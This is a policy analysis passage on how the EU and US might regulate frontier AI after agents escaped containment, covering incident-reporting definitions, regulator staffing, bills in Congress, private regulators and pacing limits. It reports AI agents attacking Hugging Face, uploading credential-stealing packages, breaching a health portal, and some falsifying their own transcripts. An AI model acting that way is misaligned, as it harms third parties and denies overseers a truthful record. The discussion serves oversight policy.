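Developers have to report only a "serious incident", and the Act's definition fits these events badly. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, explains that legislators wrote the definition for AI systems with a particular purpose and reused it unchanged for general-purpose models. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to:

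- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure under EU law, and LawAI found no sign of a serious enough breach of fundamental rights. The remaining category is harm to property, which lawyers appear to interpret here as damage to physical objects. On that reading, if agents broke into a company and copied its files, the developer would have no duty to report it.

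The Commission tried to close this gap in its guidelines on general-purpose models. It treats a serious cybersecurity breach related to a model or its physical infrastructure as a serious incident, and gives cyberattacks and "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's weights as examples. Exfiltration means copying the weights out of a secure environment. The word "self" implies that the model can be the attacker, although the rest of the wording could suggest that only attacks on a model count. The code of practice supports the broader reading, since it requires a report when a model's involvement led to a serious cybersecurity breach.

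LawAI finds this reading convincing because the duty exists to warn the regulator about systemic risks, and the EU's courts interpret a provision in light of its purpose as well as its wording. But neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court. A company facing a fine could argue that the statute uses the word "property" and that the Commission can't extend it through guidance. The Commission can't change the definition by delegated act either, so a secure fix needs a new law.

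OpenAI's agents uploaded hundreds of software packages to RubyGems, and some of these tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. That looks like a cyberattack, which the guidelines name. Soares says the Act required OpenAI to report the incident, while LawAI thinks the unclear definition may partly explain why OpenAI didn't. OpenAI also has not said whether it told the AI Office that its agents breached an Australian government health portal in June.

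The AI Office could at least amend its guidelines to make clear that attacks by a model count as reportable incidents. LawAI also wants the guidelines to cover near misses that reveal a materially greater risk, and wants the Office to treat companies that report everything as acting in good faith. Aviation regulators have long protected people who report mistakes, because they learn more that way. A weaker form of that protection might suit AI developers, but it would work only if the Office could also catch companies that don't report.

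### Models that nobody sells in Europe

Another difficulty is that the Act is a product law, and some of the agents ran on models that were not products. OpenAI says the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release. Constantin cites lawyers who think the Act's research exemption covers such testing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares there is no clear consensus.

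The Commission maintains that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run. That fits Article 55, which covers risks that arise during development. The research exemption also does not cover testing "in real world conditions", although its drafters were thinking of planned trials. But the Commission's argument is weaker for a model that stays inside the company than for one the developer later sells in Europe, because it is much harder to say which product the law is regulating.

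In July, the EU was partly lucky that the attack on Hugging Face involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July, as well as an internal model. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the incident under the Act, and that a useful report had to cover the internal model too. If only internal models had taken part, OpenAI would have had a better argument for reporting nothing.

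The power to recall a model is also useless here, because customers don't have the model. A fine would hurt more, since the Commission calculates it from worldwide turnover, but the Commission must first establish that the Act applies. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that even when a model is on the market, a company can say it has shut that model down and now uses another. He suggests orders aimed at the next incident, such as cutting models' internet access until the developer has fixed the problem.

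### Who would do the testing

In June, the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). A month later, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Commission was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. These figures may overlap, so adding them together could count some people twice.

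By any count, the safety staff is well below the 100 that the code's chairs wanted. Christoph cites a report by the group Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A single investigation can be large. The Hugging Face incident involved about 1,200 agents, roughly 700 of which joined the attack, and some falsified their own transcripts. The Office's staff must work out what those agents did or rely on OpenAI's account.

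The Office can also call on outside experts. An alert from its 60-member scientific panel can lead to an evaluation as well as a designation. The panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, according to the European Commission. The Office also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to support its testing (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

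Finding evaluators who are both skilled and independent is harder. Before appointing one, the Commission has to consider any contracts the evaluator has had with developers over at least the past 12 months. This safeguard is sensible, but the organisations with the most experience testing frontier models often gained it by working with the companies that build them.

The EU's access to models has improved. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had offered the Commission its newest model, but talks with Anthropic had not got that far, according to Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access*. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing both Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Since August the Commission has been able to compel access if a company stops cooperating. But it can't easily ask for a model it doesn't know exists, and it depends on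 incident reports and on employees who use its new whistleblower tool to learn about those models.

### Has the Commission done enough?

The Commission's defenders can point out that it needed no new law or untested legal theory to respond when the agents escaped. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the July incidents before they told the public, and within weeks it was requiring developers to answer questions about security and outside testing. In May, Christoph had warned that the Office would look reactive if it waited for a specific failure, and had advised it to start with routine requests. The Office's August requests were close to what Christoph had advised.

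The Commission also has good reasons not to rush an order. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel a fine, and the first case will have to settle whether the Act covers a model in testing and whether a digital break-in is a serious incident. If the Commission lost on either point because it had gathered its evidence badly, every developer would know the limits of the law.

However, 102 days passed between the first requests and Bloomberg's report that cases were coming, longer than the usual gap between flagship model releases. No public evidence shows that the requests led any developer to change how it contains its agents. The policy researcher Risto Uuk called the requests a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act. The Commission also appears to have learned of the RubyGems attack at about the same time as the public, when outside researchers disclosed it four months after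 it happened.

The criticism is fair about the results, but caution in the autumn caused less delay than legislators' decision in 2024 to let the duties apply for a year before anyone could enforce them. The attacks on RubyGems and Hugging Face both happened during that year. If the AI Office had held the same powers from August 2025, it could have demanded OpenAI's containment plans and tested its models before the first agent escaped. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the Office now has the legal powers it needs but lacks the political backing, money and expertise to use them immediately.

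## A voluntary accord, bills in Congress and proposals to close the gap, late 2026

The United States had no law like the one the AI Office was starting to enforce, so the Trump administration looked for ways to supervise developers without Congress. In August 2026 officials were circulating a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, in which companies building state-of-the-art models would write their own rules. The draft soon stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

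An executive order would have been a weak basis for such a body, because President Trump could have invited AI companies to set one up but could not have made them join or obey it. The best-known American example, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), has power over stockbrokers because Congress authorised bodies of this kind in 1938 and federal law requires most firms that sell securities to the public to belong to one.

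### What the companies promised

On 29 September Trump signed an executive order titled *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the order directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents. The order can't change the wording of statutes, so agencies will use the new terms while still applying laws that refer to "artificial intelligence".

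The safety promises were in a separate two-page accord that Trump and six companies signed the same day: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that a developer of frontier models should set up:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training as well as after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models don't break into other systems.
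2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The accord fits the events of that summer better than some statutes do. It covers models in training and intrusions that injure nobody, which California's SB 53 and the EU's definition of a serious incident handle badly. The companies could agree to it quickly because it creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The text states that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

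Developers had made similar promises in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, told President Biden that insiders and outsiders would test their models before release. The second layer also depends on how a company treats the staff who check its work. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees within two weeks of the accord, and that one of them believed they were fired for putting safety before the company's near-term interests.

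In October the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December the force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The deadline is 93 days after the accord, whereas Illinois's compulsory audits do not start until 2028.

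A company that chooses and pays its own auditor may prefer a lenient one. The energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001, had paid large fees to an auditor that approved its misleading accounts. Congress responded the following year by creating a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. No federal body has a similar duty to inspect AI auditors.

Ignoring the accord could still be risky for a company, even though the accord has no penalties. The Commerce Department showed in June that it was willing to shut off a model, and California's suit against OpenAI accuses the company of misleading the public about safety. A developer that signed the accord and then did nothing could face a similar accusation. But a court would have to decide what the developer had promised, and the accord's two pages of general commitments leave that fairly unclear.

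### Three bills in Congress

Congress also moved faster than usual, at first. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, seven weeks after publishing a much longer draft, the Great American AI Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls that fast for Congress on any subject. The July bill would let the government suspend a model's development or deployment. It would also override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported it.

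Eleven AI bills had passed a committee over the summer, but by 17 September none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan later revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's formal support. In early December it was one of three major proposals, along with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
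|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| How the government can stop a model | By blocking one that is dangerous | By refusing the approval that an advanced model needs before release | By blocking a release, or by an emergency order |

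All three bills would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the administration already does. A published statute would still be an improvement, because developers could read the conditions and use them to challenge a refusal.

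The SAFE AI Act would go furthest, requiring models to meet government standards and evaluators to test them before a company used them internally as well as before release. The voluntary framework in June's executive order largely leaves out internal use. Testing can itself be dangerous. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, so evaluators would also have to check the test environment.

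The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A company like Hugging Face could then claim its losses without showing that the attack met a regulator's definition of an incident. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

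There were other proposals. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner had offered a bill in September, and Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were reportedly working on another. Anthropic had been circulating its own draft, which Politico published on 16 October. David Sacks thought the draft covered too many companies, while safety advocates thought it far too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says it would arguably have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

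### If the SAFE AI Act passed tomorrow

The SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start after 18 months. If Trump signed it on 6 December 2026, those measures would apply from June 2028, five and a half years after ChatGPT's launch and nearly two years after the attack on Hugging Face. A company that releases a flagship model every two and a half months would release seven in those 18 months. If the length of tasks that models can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would double five times over the same period, from about one week of human work to about 32 weeks.

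The bill has little time to pass in this Congress, however. Its sponsors published the text only on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service, and it will lapse if it hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends and Democrats take control of both houses. If the sponsors introduced it in the new Congress that day and it moved as quickly as California's SB 53, Trump would sign it in late September 2027. Most of its duties would then start in late March 2029, two months after he leaves office. His successor could not revoke the statute by executive order, but would decide how many evaluators to hire and how often to use the power to block a model.

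The new American regulator would need some of the 18 months to recruit people who can test frontier models and to write the standards those models must meet. The EU set dates for its high-risk rules before it had the standards and authorities to apply them, and then had to postpone the rules.

But the outline also includes safety frameworks and incident reports, which California already requires from large developers. California's rules took effect three months after they were signed. Congress could set the same deadline for these duties and keep the longer wait for testing and standards. The shorter wait would also help the commerce secretary, who would otherwise have emergency powers long before having much of the information needed to use them well, as happened with Fable in June.

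### Statutes that need fewer amendments

Congress can also write a law that doesn't need amending whenever models change. The most familiar way is to put broad duties in the statute and let an agency or experts fill in the details, as the EU did with its code of practice. The statute still limits what can be delegated, so the Commission can't fix the AI Act's definition of a serious incident by itself. American judges no longer have to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so Congress would need to state clearly which definitions and thresholds the agency may change.

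Legislators can also schedule reviews of a law or give it an expiry date, so that they have to return to it. But a law with an expiry date can lapse if legislators fail to agree in time, even if nearly all of them want to keep it. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the federal programme for keeping dangerous chemicals away from terrorists, but the Senate did not act in time. The programme expired three days after the House vote, and inspectors lost their authority to visit the plants it covered. A lapse like that would be worse for frontier AI if it ended the government's power to stop a model. Congress could instead let only details such as a compute threshold expire, and have the regulator set new ones.

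A third approach makes duties depend on test results. Trump's June order does this on a voluntary basis, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The approach depends on capable testers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed framework of this kind, notes that it would bind companies only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

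A rough calculation suggests this is achievable. If five laboratories each released a flagship model every two and a half months, they would release 24 a year. At four weeks per model, two teams working all year could test them. Each team would need specialists in several dangers, and testing models before internal use would add work, but the expense would still be small for a national government. Knowing what to test for may be harder. Kinniment and colleagues concluded in November that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

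### Private regulators

Governments could also leave much of the regulating to private organisations. In 2019 Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum acceptable level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy regulation from a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, while the government would check their results and could withdraw their licences.

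Legal services in England and Wales work somewhat like this. Since the Legal Services Act 2007, a public board has overseen several approved regulators, each responsible for part of the profession. The danger for AI is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Something similar happened before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks chose and paid the credit-rating agencies that rated their mortgage securities. Many securities with the highest rating turned out to be nearly worthless.

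The verification organisations in the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts are a related idea, but they would check models for a public regulator rather than replace it. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the policy group Fathom, thinks fixed rules can't keep up and wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Capitol Releases published his comment with other endorsements of the July bill.

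Private verifiers would have about five customers, which seems too few for much of a market. A verifier that failed one frontier laboratory could lose a fifth of its possible business. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that a private assessment industry would have to start from nothing, and that with so few laboratories the government might do the work faster and more independently. Private verifiers make more sense if the rules later cover hundreds of companies.

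A self-regulatory body like FINRA also relies on private expertise, but the industry acts collectively through it. FINRA writes rules for brokers, inspects them, fines them and can expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and oversees its work. FINRA can usually draw on more knowledge of the business than a government department can when writing rules, and its members fund it.

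This arrangement has missed very large frauds. Bernard Madoff's brokerage belonged to FINRA and its predecessor for decades while he ran the largest Ponzi scheme in history. The model would also fit AI less well than finance. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can expel one without much effect on the others. A body with five or six members would struggle to expel OpenAI or Google, and its members could write rules that suit them and burden new competitors. The companies that signed the September accord already plan to meet regularly to set safety standards, so they have taken on part of this role without a supervisor.

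Private regulation may not be the fast option. It could save a government the time it takes to hire experts, but someone still has to license the private bodies, check their work and replace the bad ones, and Congress must pass a statute before any company has to use them.

### Slowing the models instead

Governments could also close the gap by slowing AI development until rules and safety methods catch up. This idea had little support among developers when EU legislators were negotiating the AI Act. By late 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for companies to coordinate the pace of frontier AI development, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested how they might do it.

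The SAFE AI Act draft would be the first federal law to address the question directly. Under the draft, CAISI could require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing frontier models. It could also require a set level of meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this power would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

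A limit on training compute alone would be much weaker than it sounds. Ho and colleagues estimate that if regulators had frozen the compute used in each training run, frontier models would still have improved more than half as fast as they did, because of better training methods. Training methods may matter even more now, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less compute than outsiders had assumed.

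Pachocki's proposal uses pretraining loss, which reflects better methods as well as extra compute. During pretraining, a model reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the average, over all tokens, of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one:

loss = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

Here N is the number of tokens and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the correct first token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69. "Perplexity" is another way to express the loss, and "log-perplexity" is the loss itself.

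*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative capabilities when OpenAI's models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know which ones. Under the proposal, developers would agree not to cross a limit until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. They would then set the next limit. The pause would last as long as the safety research took, rather than a fixed time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the measure as a good candidate for tracking progress and credits OpenAI with publishing its figures even though doing so was a real sacrifice.

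### Can anyone measure the limit?

Two companies can't compare their losses directly, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 700. If one company's system divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, its average loss is 0.7. If the other's divides it into 1,400, its average is 0.5, and its model looks much closer to a limit on how low loss may fall. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic's models would look too advanced because they use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Regulators could fix this part of the problem by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

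Cheating is harder to prevent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, examine a simple rule under which companies would train no model with a lower perplexity for at least a few months. They observe that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. They think the rule would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing development.

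Kaplan responded to Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He values loss as a research tool and wants to work on shared measures for pacing, to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he warns that a limit based on loss would have three drawbacks, which a complete system would have to mitigate. One is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, so a company could stop improving its pretraining and still make its models much better at science or hacking. Anthropic's other proposed measures, such as how much AI research is done by AI, would help show whether that was happening.

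*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting how companies use their chips. Each company would log every job run on its chips, including the hours, user, type of work and model, and publish how much of its compute went to research on new capabilities. In the paper's example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. A company could keep selling its current models and would lose less money than in a complete shutdown.

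Companies have a strong reason to disguise capability research in the logs as something else, such as safety work or customer service. Dean and Larsen accept that their basic method would not withstand this, but argue that extra checks could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. Nobody has tested that figure on a company with billions of dollars at stake.

All of these measures would require outsiders to have deep access. Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. METR's October assessment suggests what such access can and can't achieve. METR's staff could freely publish their main conclusions about risk but not most of their best evidence, and much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. A government evaluator could rely on secret evidence without publishing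 it, but would face the same uncertainty about what the evidence meant.

Measurement problems are a good reason to combine several limits and leave a margin for error, but a weaker reason to have no limit. A regulator can see that a company has doubled the compute it uses for automated research without knowing a model's exact capability.

### China and concentrated power

The most common objection is that American limits would let China catch up. An American statute wouldn't stop a Chinese laboratory from training a stronger model in China, and people elsewhere could download it if the laboratory released its weights. How much this matters depends on the length of the pause and the size of the American lead. If American companies were six months ahead and Chinese companies continued at full speed, the American companies would lose their lead in six months if they stopped completely, or in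 a year if they continued at half speed.

Supporters of slowing down have two replies. Chinese developers learn partly from American models, including by distillation, so a slower American frontier should slow them somewhat too. Export controls on chips also restrict what they can train. These replies support a pause of some months to reach a particular safety milestone, but not a permanent American speed limit, which would need an agreement with China and a way to verify it.

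The other objection is that these powers would give too few people too much control. Under the SAFE AI Act, officials could decide which models people may use and how fast each company may improve them. They could favour companies that supported the president, and the June action against Anthropic gives that worry some basis. A limit that developers agreed among themselves could be just as harmful, because it would preserve the leaders' advantage over new competitors. American antitrust law also normally forbids competitors to agree to restrict output. Companies could reduce the legal risk by each adopting a limit individually, which is how Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea, but any of them could then drop its limit when a rival pulled ahead.

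A statute can deal with some of this. Jacobs and her colleagues promise due process along with government oversight, and Congress could require published standards, written reasons and quick court review. It could also apply growth limits only to the largest developers, so that a new company could catch up. These protections would make the power slower to use, which is acceptable for a limit on growth over several months. A court could review an emergency order after the model was offline, as long as it had to do so within days.
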